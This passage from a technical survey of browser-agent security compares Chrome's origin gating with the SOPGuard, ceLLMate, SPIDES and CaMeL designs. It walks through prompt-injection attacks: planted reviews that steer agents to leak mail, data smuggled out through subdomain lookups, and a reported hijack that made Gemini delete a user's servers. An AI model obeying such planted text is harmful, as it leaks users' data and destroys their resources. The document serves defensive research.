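If the gating function instead admits the mail site, perhaps because the shop has emailed her a confirmation code, the attacker still needs a way to get the email out. To send it to his own site, he would need the gating function to admit that site too, and the address check should stop the agent from writing the email's text into an address. But the agent can write to the shop, and anyone can read the shop's reviews, so a hijacked agent could post the email as a review unless the Critic rejected the action or the user stopped it.

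The origin sets allow the profile attack because the agent never leaves the shop. (Account settings on a separate subdomain would have their own origin, but a gating model could reasonably admit a shop's account pages during a purchase.) That leaves two judgements, and no fixed rule, to stop the attack. The Critic might reject the profile edit as irrelevant to buying shoes, but buying shoes also involves entering an address into a form on the shop's site, so whether the Critic catches the attack may depend on how much detail the metadata contains. The agent might also pause if it classifies the edit as consequential.

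The fake shop would probably succeed, because its site is relevant to buying running shoes and a $95 pair serves the shopper's goal. The injection classifier has nothing to detect because the page contains no instructions to the agent. Chrome also scans pages for conventional scams, and the source code from Chromium (2025) lists lookalike domains, which imitate the names of other websites, among the reasons to block the agent from acting on an address. These measures may catch a fraudster who copies a famous shop or reuses a known scam site. If he has invented a new shop, Chrome leaves the final step to the shopper, who sees a plausible page and a price within her limit.

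### What Google has released

Chrome's first version was simpler than the published design. According to Parker, it tracked only the read-writable set, because Google wanted to see how people's tasks interacted with the limits before tuning them. With a single list, Chrome can't let the agent read a site without also letting it type there. In Bloomberg's *Google Chrome’s AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users* (2026), a Google product director gives the example of a family trip, for which the agent opens airline and hotel websites to compare prices. The agent only needs to read most of those sites, but it can also submit forms on them. In the earlier example with three sites, the single list leaves six routes for data instead of two.

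Leaving out the read-only set could also matter for iframes. Wang and colleagues built pages that contained a frame from another origin, then asked an agent to summarize the page and write the summary in a text box there. BrowserOS, an open-source browser with a built-in agent, copied data from the frame into the page every time, with no attacker involved. They didn't test Chrome, but hiding unlisted frames would prevent this kind of leak.

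It is unclear how much of the full design is now active. In *Future Mode Part 2*, an August post for business customers, Berschadski (2026) described the Critic, the limit to relevant origins and the stops for human approval, but didn't mention separate lists for reading and writing. In Chromium's public code, which carries a 2025 copyright notice, the gating of navigations between origins and the confirmation for sensitive sites are on by default, but the confirmation of each navigation to a new origin is off. According to comments in the accompanying header file, this last confirmation normally relies on a call to a server, and a trial mode can log the server's answer without acting on it.

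Google can override such defaults for groups of users, so the code doesn't show what a subscriber's browser does. It does contain a few details that Parker left out. By default, a tool request can implicitly allow a new origin. A setting that blanks out other sites' frames in the agent's screenshots is part of a screenshot method that is off by default. Other switches, on by default, block one kind of file picker and leave the download picker for the user to handle. Choosing a file in a picker can grant a website access to it, so the picker would offer little protection if a hijacked agent could choose the file.

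Google launched the agent as "auto browse" on 28 January 2026. It was at first available in the US to subscribers of the two most expensive AI plans, AI Pro and AI Ultra. In August, *Tap into the power of Gemini in Chrome on Android* (Dsilva, 2026) announced it for the same subscribers' Android phones. Hindustan Times' *Google Chrome can turn your desktop or Android device into an agentic* reported the launch in India, with up to 20 requests a day on AI Pro and 200 on AI Ultra.

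*Chrome’s auto browse feature is coming to the cheaper AI Plus tier* (McNeal, 2026) reports that Google extended auto browse to the AI Plus plan in December, but only in the US and India. Jacob Bank, a Google vice president, said he had used auto browse to fill out a school lottery form of more than ten pages for his daughter. Origin limits suit a job like that because the agent needs to type on only one website, but they restrict the agent less when a task covers a dozen sites.

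### Tests and reported flaws

Google tests the agent with automated systems that generate malicious websites, starting from attacks that security researchers wrote. Parker said Google uses the attacks' success rates to judge engineering changes, but he published no figures, so Chrome can't be compared with the models Anthropic has given numbers for. Google also offers outside researchers up to $20,000 for demonstrating a breach of the agent's security boundaries.

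At the Black Hat conference in August 2026, researchers from the security company Zenity presented attacks on five AI browsing products, using instructions planted in calendar invitations, emails and social media posts. SC Media's *Agentic anarchy* reported that Chrome did best. The researchers couldn't get Gemini to tamper with the user's local files, and they had difficulty making it open a malicious address but eventually succeeded. They also made it delete servers the user was renting from Amazon. Google was the only one of the five companies to fix every flaw they reported.

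SC Media doesn't specify what the user had asked Gemini to do or which protections were active. If the task already involved Amazon's site, the gating function would not have blocked it, and only the Critic and the pause before consequential actions could have prevented the deletion. If the task didn't involve Amazon, the gate failed as well. Michael Bargury, Zenity's chief technology officer, concluded that telling a model what not to do is mostly useless and that developers should build hard limits into code. Chrome's protection of local files fits his argument. Server deletion is harder to handle this way, because a fixed rule against it would also block users who want the agent to delete servers.

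All five products had another weakness that Chrome's design doesn't address. A malicious website could fill the browser's history with pages the user never chose to visit, and the AI could then report them as her own browsing. The agent would still be following her instructions, so it wouldn't have been hijacked, but it would be relying on false records.

Researchers at Unit 42 found an earlier flaw that let a malicious browser extension bypass the model and take over the panel in which Gemini runs. Google released a fix in early January, before auto browse launched. According to Security MEA's *Vulnerability in Chrome Allowed Extensions to Hijack New Gemini Panel*, an extension with only basic permissions could have used the panel to reach the camera, microphone and local files, and to take screenshots of any website. Origin sets and the Critic restrict what the planner does, so they would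 not have stopped an extension that used the panel's privileges. Like the front end of DevTools, the panel needs protection from other code in the browser because it has more privileges than an ordinary page.

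## SOPGuard, ceLLMate and SPIDES: three research designs for browser agents

Chrome's origin sets control which websites an agent may read and write on, but they don't track data as it moves between those sites. If the agent may read a user's mail and write on a forum, it can type any of her mail into the forum. The same-origin policy doesn't prevent this, because the agent, rather than a script, moves the data. Three research designs published since December 2025 try to prevent such leaks. SOPGuard checks where text came from before the agent types it, ceLLMate checks the requests that the browser sends to websites, and SPIDES hides parts of each page from the agent.

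### How data gets past the same-origin policy

*Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, a January 2026 analysis by the security company Trail of Bits, describes attacks on several browsers with built-in agents. It doesn't name the products because their makers declined to coordinate on disclosure. Its threat model has four trust zones: the chat, which includes everything in the agent's context; outside companies' servers, such as those that run the model; the websites the user visits; and the rest of the internet, including the attacker's pages.

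Every tool the agent uses moves data between these zones. The company sorts the unwanted movements into four classes:

- INJECTION: text from an untrusted source enters the chat.
- CTX_IN ("context in"): private data from a website enters the chat.
- REV_CTX_IN ("reverse context in"): something in the chat changes the user's state on a website or in her browser, for example by logging her in.
- CTX_OUT ("context out"): data from the chat leaves in a request to the outside.

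INJECTION alone made an agent claim that Yuri Gagarin was the first person on the Moon. Adding CTX_OUT let the researchers steal the conversation, and adding CTX_IN as well let them steal data from websites where the user was logged in. In an attack using REV_CTX_IN, a web page told the agent to open a login link that signed the user in to the attacker's account, where the user might then enter private information by mistake.

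Blocking requests to unfamiliar websites doesn't prevent every data leak. In one test, the researchers made the agent put stolen data in front of a permitted address, as in leaked-data.wikipedia.org. No such website exists, but the computer still looks up the name, and anyone watching the network can read it if the lookup is unencrypted.

Trail of Bits recommends extending the same-origin policy to agents. The browser would keep a list of every origin whose content has entered the chat. If the list were empty, the agent could send requests anywhere. With one origin on the list, it could send requests only to that origin. With two or more, it could send no requests, because nobody can tell which origin influenced the model.

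This rule would stop the mail attack, since an agent that has read the shop's page could no longer open the shopper's mail. It would also stop nearly every errand that involves two websites. It wouldn't fully stop one of the company's own attacks, in which a direct message on Instagram told the agent to collect the names of the user's contacts or snippets of her messages. If the agent could write in Instagram's chat, it could leak them there without leaving the origin.

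Browser makers have not settled on a common rule for what agents may reach. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, examined seven browsers with agents and found a wide variety of design decisions. According to the University of Washington, where they work, four of the seven gave attackers a way around the same-origin policy, and the researchers successfully attacked one.

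### SOPBench

Wang and colleagues published SOPBench, a benchmark that measures how often agents break the same-origin policy, in June 2026. Each test has a source page with private information and a sink page where a leak would end up. The ten kinds of source include banks, email and pharmacies, and the five kinds of sink are X, Discord, GitHub, Reddit and Google Forms. Most of the pages are imitations written by an AI model, so the tests put nobody's real data at risk.

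In an attack test, the user first asks the agent to do a task on the source page that involves her private data. She then asks it to do an ordinary task on the sink page, such as commenting on a post. The attacker has planted text there that tells the agent to include the data from the source page. Wang and colleagues count a violation only if the agent writes exactly the data the attacker wanted, so the results leave out partial leaks.

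None of the five agentic browsers tested (VisualWebArena, SeeAct, BrowserOS, Perplexity Comet and ChatGPT Atlas), which ran six models in total, reliably resisted the attacks. Atlas, running GPT-5.5, leaked the data in 99 of 150 runs, although the attacks on it used only manually written text.

Leak rates varied widely by sink. BrowserOS with GPT-5.4 leaked data into Google Forms in every run for nine of the ten kinds of source, but into Reddit in only about 20% of runs on average. One likely reason is that the attacker controls a whole form, which is also a natural place to type personal details, but only one post or comment on Reddit. When the researchers had another model refine the planted text over repeated attempts, the Reddit average rose to about 54%.

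With no text planted by an attacker, BrowserOS leaked information from embedded frames, but it never leaked any when it visited the same kinds of pages one after the other.

Wang and colleagues also tested five programs that try to detect planted text, and none was accurate enough to rely on. WebSentinel missed at most 1% of the malicious pages but flagged between 6% and 44% of clean ones, depending on the site. BrowseSafe missed between 41% and 64% of the malicious pages.

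### SOPGuard: labelling what the agent has read

SOPGuard, which Wang and colleagues added to BrowserOS, is a form of information-flow control that uses origins as labels. Suppose the agent reads the shopper's order history and her mail, works out how much she has spent this year, and starts to type the total into a forum:

1. When the agent reads each page, SOPGuard stores the text together with the page's origin.
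2. When the agent produces the total, SOPGuard has the model list the stored items it used, and labels the total with all of their origins.
3. When the agent starts to type, SOPGuard compares the labels on the text with the forum's origin.
4. The origins differ, so SOPGuard pauses the action and shows her a pop-up that names them. The agent types the total only if she approves.

Her approval turns the transfer into something she has authorized, like copying and pasting by hand, which the same-origin policy has always allowed.

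Labeling new text is the difficult part. Applying the label of every page the agent has read to everything it writes would interrupt the user constantly, so SOPGuard relies on the model to identify the sources it used.

To check that account, Wang and colleagues compared it with labels assigned by people. They scored each answer by dividing the number of origins on both lists by the number on at least one, so a model that names only the shop when the text came from the shop and the mail scores one half. GPT-5.4 and OpenAI's o3 averaged at least 0.955 with up to ten origins, while the smaller GPT-5.4-mini did worse. A wrong label does not always change what SOPGuard does. If text from the shop and the mail carries only the shop's label, SOPGuard would let the agent type it into the shop's website, but would still interrupt if the agent tried to type it anywhere else.

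SOPGuard cut the violation rate on SOPBench to 0.00, both with and without an attack. Tasks took 2.07–5.79% longer, and the agent's scores on four sets of ordinary tasks didn't change significantly, though with only five runs per setting, the comparison could have missed a small loss. The zero violation rate also depends on the user, because data still leaks if the user clicks Approve.

### ceLLMate: checking requests instead of clicks

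Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) argue in *CELLMATE* that rules for agents shouldn't be enforced on clicks and keystrokes, because these carry too little meaning. A rule that lets an agent click at position (246, 1023) is useless because the target depends on the website, page and screen size. The same kind of click can open an email or delete it. Banning particular actions doesn't work well either. When the researchers blocked an agent from navigating directly to Hacker News, it searched for the site on DuckDuckGo and clicked the result.

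HTTP requests, the messages a browser sends to a website's server, are much more informative. The agent might reach a "delete" button in many ways, but nothing changes in the user's account until the browser sends the request to delete. On the software site GitLab, for example, adding a login key to an account always involves a request of one type to one address. ceLLMate, which runs as a Chrome extension, intercepts each request and checks it against a policy. This comes closer to complete mediation than monitoring only one of the agent's tools.

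Meng and colleagues want each website to explain what its requests mean by publishing an "agent sitemap", which lists the security-relevant ones under names such as ViewCart and PlaceOrder. The site's developers, or a trusted third party such as a company's administrators, then write policies using these names. One policy might let the agent view the cart, and another might let it place an order if the total is below a limit.

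When the user gives the agent a task, a language model picks the websites the agent needs and then the smallest set of policies that would let it complete the task. The model receives only the user's request and the list of policies, so text on a web page can't influence its choice. The user confirms or edits the selection, which then stays fixed until she changes it. Choosing policies from a list is much easier than writing one from scratch, which Christodorescu and colleagues consider an unsolved problem, but someone has to write the listed policies first.

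The spending limit shows how much detail a policy can require. On Amazon, the cart total appears on the checkout page but not in the request that places the order, so ceLLMate has to read it from the page and keep it up to date. A $50 limit wouldn't stop an agent from placing two $49 orders, so policies can include a counter that allows only one order.

Meng and colleagues tested how well language models select policies for 209 tasks on shopping, travel and software sites. GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each chose exactly the right policies for at least 94% of the tasks in every category. They were less accurate on shopping tasks that also required a value, such as a price limit, and got everything right 81–97% of the time. In one error, the user wanted a sofa under $300 added to her wish list, but the model gave the agent permission to add it to her shopping cart.

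To test enforcement, the researchers wrote twelve scripts that did what a completely hijacked agent would do on GitLab, such as deleting projects or stealing access tokens. The user's task required only reading and writing issues, and ceLLMate blocked all twelve scripts. ceLLMate made browsing 7.25% slower with a sitemap of 100 entries and 15% slower with 300, not counting the model's inference time, which is usually longer.

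ceLLMate doesn't examine what the agent does with an action it is allowed to take. An agent that may comment on issues can put a secret in a comment. For this reason, the researchers didn't use the Reddit attacks in the benchmark from which they took their GitLab attacks, since most of those involve posting harmful text where the agent is allowed to post. ceLLMate also doesn't filter WebSockets, a separate channel that many websites use for live updates.

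### SPIDES: labelling parts of a page

A shop's product page can contain the shop's own description, a stranger's review and the user's saved card number, all from the same origin. *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026), published in October 2026 by researchers from Microsoft and two European institutes, treats them differently. The user lists the origins whose operators she trusts, and those operators label the elements of their pages. One kind of label records whether the text is trusted, and the other records which websites may receive it. A shop would mark the review as untrusted and the card number as readable only by the user and the shop. Everything on a website outside her list counts as untrusted and public.

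The agent starts with a clean context, and SPIDES substitutes a placeholder such as [var_2] for any text that would taint it. As in the dual LLM pattern, the agent can pass the placeholder to a second model that has no tools, and the answer comes back as another placeholder. If the agent needs to read the text, it can ask for it. From then on, depending on the text's labels, SPIDES treats the whole context as untrusted or restricts which websites may receive what the agent writes.

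Two policies decide what the agent may do:

- Trusted action: no untrusted information is in the agent's context or in the content of the action.
- Permitted flow: the website that would receive the data is an authorized reader of everything in the context and in the action.

SPIDES requires clicking, submitting a form or opening a page on a trusted website to satisfy the trusted-action policy, because these actions might use the user's account. The same actions on other websites, and typing without submitting on any site, can satisfy either policy. The agent can always look at pages but can never run arbitrary code. The user has to approve any action that breaks the rules.

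Allowing an action that satisfies either policy lets the agent do legitimate tasks across websites, but gives less protection from the agent's own mistakes. If the agent's context is trusted, it is allowed to type the user's private data into any website, whereas SOPGuard would interrupt it as soon as the origins differed.

### Testing SPIDES and SOPGuard on the same attacks

Zverev and colleagues built MicroNet, a closed collection of 28 linked websites with every element labelled. It has 56 ordinary tasks, 22 of which require moving data between origins, and 56 attacks. Half of the attacks are meant to steal data, and half to make the agent do something with the user's account. The attackers use their own websites, posts on honest websites, and frames such as advertisements.

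The researchers assumed the model would follow any planted instructions that reached it. When that happened, they replaced its response with the actions the attacker wanted, so the results don't depend on how well each model resists persuasion. They also tested SOPGuard and an agent with no defence under the same conditions. SPIDES blocked every attack with all five models. The task and attack totals below combine the paper's separate figures for two types of task and two types of attack.

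| Model | Tasks completed: no defence | Tasks completed: SOPGuard | Tasks completed: SPIDES | Successful attacks: no defence | Successful attacks: SOPGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.1% | 93.2% | 86.1% | 95.7% | 57.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 88.2% | 85.7% | 77.1% | 95.0% | 58.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58.2% | 58.2% | 67.1% | 57.5% | 53.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.9% | 66.1% | 69.3% | 71.8% | 65.7% |
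| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.9% | 90.0% | 82.1% | 92.5% | 73.2% |

SPIDES completed fewer tasks than the undefended agent with three of the five models. It completed more with Opus 5.5, partly because that model's safety filters blocked some tasks involving passwords or phishing messages, and SPIDES hid that content from the model.

SOPGuard did much worse on MicroNet than on its own benchmark, SOPBench, because SOPBench contains only leaks between origins. In MicroNet, 26 of the 56 attacks stay within one origin, and SOPGuard has no rule against an unwanted purchase or deletion that moves no data between websites. Each team chose the attacks for its own benchmark, so MicroNet may favour SPIDES just as SOPBench favours SOPGuard.

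Another design in the test, UCM, also hides untrusted text but lets the second model pass short answers, such as a number or a choice from a list, to the agent. UCM stopped all the planted instructions. But attacks that supplied false data the task depended on succeeded 43–63% of the time, because even a single number could steer the agent's next action.

SPIDES needed an average of 1.84 human approvals per completed task, compared with 0.22 for SOPGuard, which asks less often partly because it does not address most of the attacks. The researchers also compared the designs after making each one request approval wherever its guarantees would otherwise be weaker than those of SPIDES. With at most eight user approvals allowed, SPIDES then completed more tasks than SOPGuard with every model. SPIDES cost an estimated $0.37–1.42 per task, about twice as much as the undefended agent.

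### Is the origin the right boundary?

Zverev and colleagues use two of their cases to argue that the origin is a poor main boundary for agents. In one, the user wants to check a discount, so the agent has to carry a product's name from a deals website to a shopping search engine. This is harmless, but SOPGuard interrupted the user in all 25 runs, while SPIDES needed no approval in 21. In the other, a direct message on a social network tells the agent to copy the user's private recovery email address into her public profile on the same network. Because the attack stayed within one origin, SOPGuard never interrupted and the attack succeeded in all 25 runs, while SPIDES stopped it every time.

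The students' pages on Barth's university server had the same problem before agents existed. But an agent can read strangers' text on a page as instructions, so an honest website with comments or messages can now endanger its users even if its code has no bugs.

The origin has the advantage of requiring no cooperation from websites, because the browser can work it out from the address. ceLLMate needs a sitemap for each website, and SPIDES needs labels on individual elements that stay correct whenever the page changes. Zverev and colleagues compare the labels to the information that many websites already provide for screen readers and think the effort would be modest. Meng and colleagues doubt that websites will soon offer agents dedicated interfaces, since most sites took about two decades to adopt encryption. The same doubt applies to ceLLMate's sitemaps, although an employer could write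 its own for the few websites its staff use.

SPIDES still relies partly on the origin. Its labels list authorized readers as origins, so they can't specify that one person on a social network may see a message and another may not. Labels within the page identify which text is dangerous or private, but the browser must also determine who would receive the data, and the origin is its most reliable way to do that.

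### The shopper's two attacks

In the mail attack, the review tells the agent to open the shopper's mail and copy an email to another site. SOPGuard would let the agent open the mail but would interrupt when it tried to type the email's text into the other site. The shopper would see that data from her mail was going to an unfamiliar website, and she would probably refuse. This protection works only if SOPGuard also checks the web addresses the agent opens, because a web address can carry stolen text.

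With ceLLMate, the agent couldn't open her mail, because a policy for buying shoes wouldn't include it. But she would have to name the shop in her request. Meng and colleagues' system rejects a request such as "purchase a coffee maker" and grants no permissions, because the request doesn't say which website the agent may use.

SPIDES would hide the review, so the instructions wouldn't reach the agent. If the agent chose to read the review, perhaps to find out whether the shoes run small, its context would become untrusted, and it would need her approval to open her mail or buy the shoes.

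The profile attack, in which the agent copies her address into her public profile at the shop, shows the differences between the designs more clearly. SOPGuard would not intervene, as in the recovery-email case. ceLLMate would block the change if the shop's sitemap distinguished editing a public profile from entering a delivery address and the policies for the purchase covered only the delivery address. This protection would depend entirely on the shop's developers having foreseen the distinction.

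SPIDES would let the agent type the address into the profile because the shop is already authorized to read it. It would then refuse the click on "Save changes" because the click came from an untrusted context. Zverev and colleagues assume that nothing important happens on a website until the user submits something. If a shop saved each field as the agent typed, her address could become public before the agent clicked anything.

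### What each design trusts

SOPGuard puts the agent's model inside the trusted computing base, because the model reports which sources it used. To test whether an attacker could exploit this, Wang and colleagues planted text that told the agent to leak data and also tried to make the model report that the leaked text came only from the attacker's page. Over 100 cases, handwritten text barely raised the violation rate. Text refined by another model raised it slightly and took many more attempts. The attack is difficult because the planted text has to do both things at once, and because SOPGuard doesn't consult the model if the leaked text matches something it has already stored. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks might work, including attacks on results the agent produces before it reaches the final page.

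ceLLMate trusts the people who write sitemaps and policies, the model that selects the policies, and every other extension in the browser, since a malicious one could interfere with the requests. If a sitemap omits or misdescribes a request, ceLLMate's protection for that request falls back to whatever the browser would provide without it. Because the test scripts acted directly for the attacker, no cleverer wording would have made them more dangerous. But they tried only actions that the policy forbade. Nobody tested what an attacker could achieve with the permitted ones.

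SPIDES doesn't rely on the model to resist attacks, but it relies heavily on websites' labels. On a trusted website, an element without a label counts as trusted and public, which is the reverse of Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe defaults. If the shop forgot to label its reviews, the attacker's instructions would reach the agent in a context that SPIDES treated as trusted, and the agent could then open the shopper's mail and send an email anywhere without her approval. A wrong entry on the user's list of trusted websites would be just as serious, because a dishonest operator could then mark his own text as trusted.

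The MicroNet tests didn't examine wrong labels. They were also less adaptive for false data than for planted instructions. In the 50 attacks with planted instructions, the researchers gave the attacker full control of the model's response, but in the six with false data they used a prepared text and let the model respond normally. They also assumed an ideal user who rejected every request that an attacker had influenced, although a real user would have to judge from the request itself whether this had happened.

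## CaMeL: fixing the plan before reading untrusted text

SOPGuard, ceLLMate and SPIDES all let an agent choose its next step as it goes. CaMeL, a research system from Google DeepMind, has a model write the steps as a program before the agent reads any untrusted text, so that text on a page can't add a step. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), building on an idea Simon Willison published two years earlier.

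### Two models, one of them expected to fail

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes splitting an assistant's work between two language models, so that it can summarize email without obeying a message that tells it to delete everything. A *privileged* model takes the user's request and can use tools, such as sending email. A *quarantined* model reads text written by strangers and has no tools. Willison wrote that the quarantined model "is expected to have the potential to go rogue at any moment".

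An ordinary program, the controller, carries data between them. When the user asks for a summary of her latest email, it works like this:

1. The privileged model asks for the email. The controller fetches it and stores it under the name $VAR1.
2. The privileged model asks for a summary of $VAR1. The controller gives the text to the quarantined model and stores the answer as $VAR2.
3. The privileged model asks the controller to display $VAR2, and the summary appears on the user's screen.

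The privileged model receives only the variable names, so instructions in the email never reach it. Willison allowed one exception, for when the quarantined model has to choose from a fixed list of categories. The controller can then pass on the answer after checking that it is on the list.

The quarantined model is the component assumed to be compromised, like the child process in OpenSSH, and the controller resembles OpenSSH's monitor. The privileged model has no close counterpart in OpenSSH, because the programmers fixed the order of the login steps when they wrote the monitor. An assistant needs different steps for every request, so a model has to write them. The trusted computing base therefore includes a language model, but that model reads only the user's words.

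### Sending Bob a document

Debenedetti and colleagues found a gap in this design. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, acknowledged it and retold their example. A user asks her assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and says that the document's name and Bob's email address are in the meeting notes. CaMeL's privileged model turns this request into a program in a restricted form of the Python language. A simplified version might look like this:

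```
notes    = find_meeting_notes()
address  = ask_quarantined("Find Bob's email address", notes, EmailAddress)
name     = ask_quarantined("Find the document Bob wanted", notes, Text)
document = fetch_file(name)
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=document)
```

CaMeL's interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program one line at a time:

1. It fetches the notes and attaches tags that record where they came from and who may read them. CaMeL calls these tags capabilities, although they describe data, whereas Hardy's capabilities were tickets that a program held.
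2. It has the quarantined model look for the address. The answer must have the form of an email address. The interpreter tags it as derived from the notes.
3. It gets the document's name in the same way, with the same tag.
4. It fetches the file, which has its own list of permitted readers.
5. Before sending anything, it runs the policy for the email tool, which checks the tags. If the recipient isn't one the user trusts, or may not read the document, the interpreter blocks the email or asks her to approve it.

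Suppose an attacker adds a line to the notes telling the assistant to forward every contract to him. The quarantined model may follow this instruction, but it can only return an address or a name, and the program has no step that forwards contracts. The 2023 design would stop this attack too.

The attacker could instead replace Bob's address with his own. The program would then run the same steps but send the document to the wrong person, and the 2023 design would allow it. CaMeL stops this at line 5 because the address is tagged as coming from the notes and the user has never approved it.

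The attacker could also keep the address and replace the document's name with that of a salary spreadsheet. The check at line 5 fails if Bob isn't allowed to read the spreadsheet; otherwise, the interpreter sends it.

### What the interpreter can't check

CaMeL's fixed program therefore determines which actions the agent can take, and its tags and policies limit where data can go. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), which analyses such designs mathematically, concludes that when the plan is fixed, an injection cannot add a tool call and "can only make an answer wrong".

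CaMeL's design does not check whether an answer is right. OpenSSH's monitor can check a password against its own records. CaMeL's interpreter can similarly compare an address with the user's contacts, but it has no record of which document Bob wanted. A fake shop's catalogue would fit a plan to buy shoes as well as an honest shop's would.

CaMeL also treats the user's request as trusted. Willison warned in 2023 that someone could trick a user into pasting an attacker's text into the chat, where it would reach the privileged model directly. In *Operationalizing CaMeL*, Tallam and Miller (2025) object that CaMeL also doesn't inspect the output it shows the user. If a summary repeats a planted line such as "forward this file to the finance team", with the attacker's address attached, the user might forward the file herself.

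Somebody also has to write and maintain a policy for each tool, which Debenedetti and colleagues listed as a limitation. Tallam and Miller expect inconsistent and duplicated rules in companies with hundreds of tools. If the policies are strict, users get more approval requests and may stop reading the requests before approving them.

### Gaps in the tags

Tagging has to do more than copy a label from one variable to the next. Suppose a program sends an outsider the number 1 if the user's private notes mention a merger, and 0 if they don't. Neither number is copied from the notes, so a system that tracks only copied data would allow both messages, and the outsider would learn whether the notes mention a merger. CaMeL can also tag what a program does inside a branch that depends on private data.

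Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found that this still misses information revealed by what a program doesn't do. If a program leaves a variable unchanged because an account balance is high, the variable reveals something about the balance, but CaMeL doesn't tag it. They also found that when a program fails and the privileged model uses the error message to write another, the tags don't carry over. Whether a policy blocked an attempt can reveal one bit of a secret, and enough attempts can reveal all of it. CaMeL censors the error messages to reduce this risk, but without any formal guarantee.

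These gaps would probably be hard to exploit from a web page, since an attacker can't write the program and the privileged model doesn't read the attacker's text. But they show why the interpreter needs as much scrutiny as OpenSSH's monitor. Garby and colleagues wrote their own interpreter, with machine-checked proofs that its labels follow every flow their theorem covers. *CaMeLoT* (2026) extends CaMeL with a check before execution. It derives formal rules from a written policy, tests the program against them, and has the model revise a program that fails.

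### Results on AgentDojo

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents use simulated banking, messaging, travel and office tools while attackers plant instructions in the data. In the revised version of their paper, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent.

The result depends on the model. With GPT-4o, CaMeL completed 53.6% of tasks and no attacks succeeded, according to CaMeL's published figures, as cited in *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025). In that paper's own test, GPT-4o without a defence completed 83.0% of tasks, and 57.7% of attacks succeeded. CaMeL also used about 2.8 times as many input tokens (the units of text that models process) and 2.7 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent.

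Researchers who have since run CaMeL themselves report lower completion rates. *SecureClaw* (2026) describes a rival system and compares it with an adapted version of CaMeL's code. Garby and colleagues tested only the sixteen banking tasks, running each three times.

| Test | Tasks completed with CaMeL | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Published result, GPT-4o | 53.6% | 83.0% with no defence, as Bhagwatkar and colleagues measured it |
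| *SecureClaw*, all tasks | 29.9% | 60.8% with SecureClaw |
| Garby and colleagues, banking, GPT-5.2 | 37.5% | 66.7% with CaMeL's policies off |
| Garby and colleagues, banking, MiMo-v2.5 | 37.5% | 70.8% with CaMeL's policies off |

The banking figures have wide margins of error, but the policies clearly prevent many tasks. Several of these tasks require the agent to read a file and make a payment based on it. The file is untrusted and payments require trusted values, so a strict policy blocks the payment. In ordinary use, the user could approve some of these payments.

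Garby and colleagues also separated the attacks the plan stops from those that need a policy. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needs a step the program would never contain. If the user asks for a summary of her transactions, for instance, the program has no step that sends money. In the other 47, the program already includes a step the attacker can use, such as a payment.

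With the policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack in the runs that finished, while 5 of 622 succeeded with them off. In two of those, the user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The privileged model wrote a program that could call any of the tools, and the attacker's text in the file determined which ones it called.

AgentDojo's attacks are weak, which may be why halving the number of completed tasks to stop five attacks looks like a poor tradeoff. Bhagwatkar and colleagues stopped all of the benchmark's attacks while completing 74.1% of the tasks, by having a model remove suspicious text from tool outputs. They took this as a sign that researchers need harder benchmarks. Such a filter also reads the attacker's text, a weakness that Nasr and colleagues exploited in other defences.

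Garby and colleagues recovered much of the lost usefulness with an agent called Randori. Before seeing any outside data, its model can write exceptions into the program, each allowing a particular untrusted value to be used for a particular purpose. With GPT-5.2, Randori completed 75% of the banking tasks. Two attacks succeeded in 1,296 runs across three models, and both replaced a file that the user had told the agent to use for a payment. Without the exceptions, Randori blocked this attack but could no longer do the task. As with the plumber's altered invoice, the agent did what the user asked, using false information.

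### Why websites are harder to plan for

AgentDojo's tools are functions with names and fixed inputs, so a model can write a program that uses them without seeing any data. But it still needs to know what each tool's output will look like. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of agents, reports that the researchers had to add this information to the tool descriptions, as the original CaMeL team had done. An ordinary agent can look at the output instead.

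Websites rarely provide such descriptions. A shop might show a cookie banner, require a login, or have moved the "buy" button since last week. An ordinary agent handles this by looking at the page after every step, but each look gives an attacker another chance to hijack it.

*Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm* (2026) argues that most web tasks can be planned in advance. It reports that a fixed program could handle 81% of the tasks in WebArena, a benchmark built on imitations of real websites, without calling a model as it ran. The other 19% needed a model to interpret something along the way, but no task needed a new plan. This assumes that websites offer programs a reliable set of operations, and the paper concludes that the lack of such operations is the main obstacle to the approach.

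*Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) introduces Baya, an agent that tries to get around this obstacle, but only for tasks it can plan in advance. If a user asks an agent to follow the instructions on a web page, no model can plan the steps without reading the page.

### A complete plan with branches

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. It argues that the situations an agent might meet at each step are predictable enough to list, even though nobody can predict exactly what the screen will show. The privileged model writes a plan with a branch for each situation.

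For the shopper, the plan might first check whether a browser is open and open one if not. It would then load the shop's site, check for a cookie banner, dismiss it if necessary and search for running shoes. At each step, the quarantined model describes the screen, another call to a model compares the description with the plan's prediction, and the interpreter takes the matching branch. The quarantined model also finds the coordinates of buttons. Its output can affect which branch runs but can't add a branch to the plan.

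Such plans averaged 213 lines and 41 tool calls, compared with 52 lines and 5 tool calls for AgentDojo. About half of the steps were fallbacks that a given run didn't use.

Foerster and colleagues tested the design on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in ordinary desktop programs and a browser. Of the 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed as an ordinary agent, the system with a plan fixed in advance completed 31 on the first attempt and 62 within five. Isolation reduced performance less for UI-TARS, a small open model. It completed 60 of 339 tasks without isolation, and with isolation it completed 51 on the first attempt and 77 within three. Performance depended mostly on the model that wrote the plan, so a small agent gains from a stronger planner.

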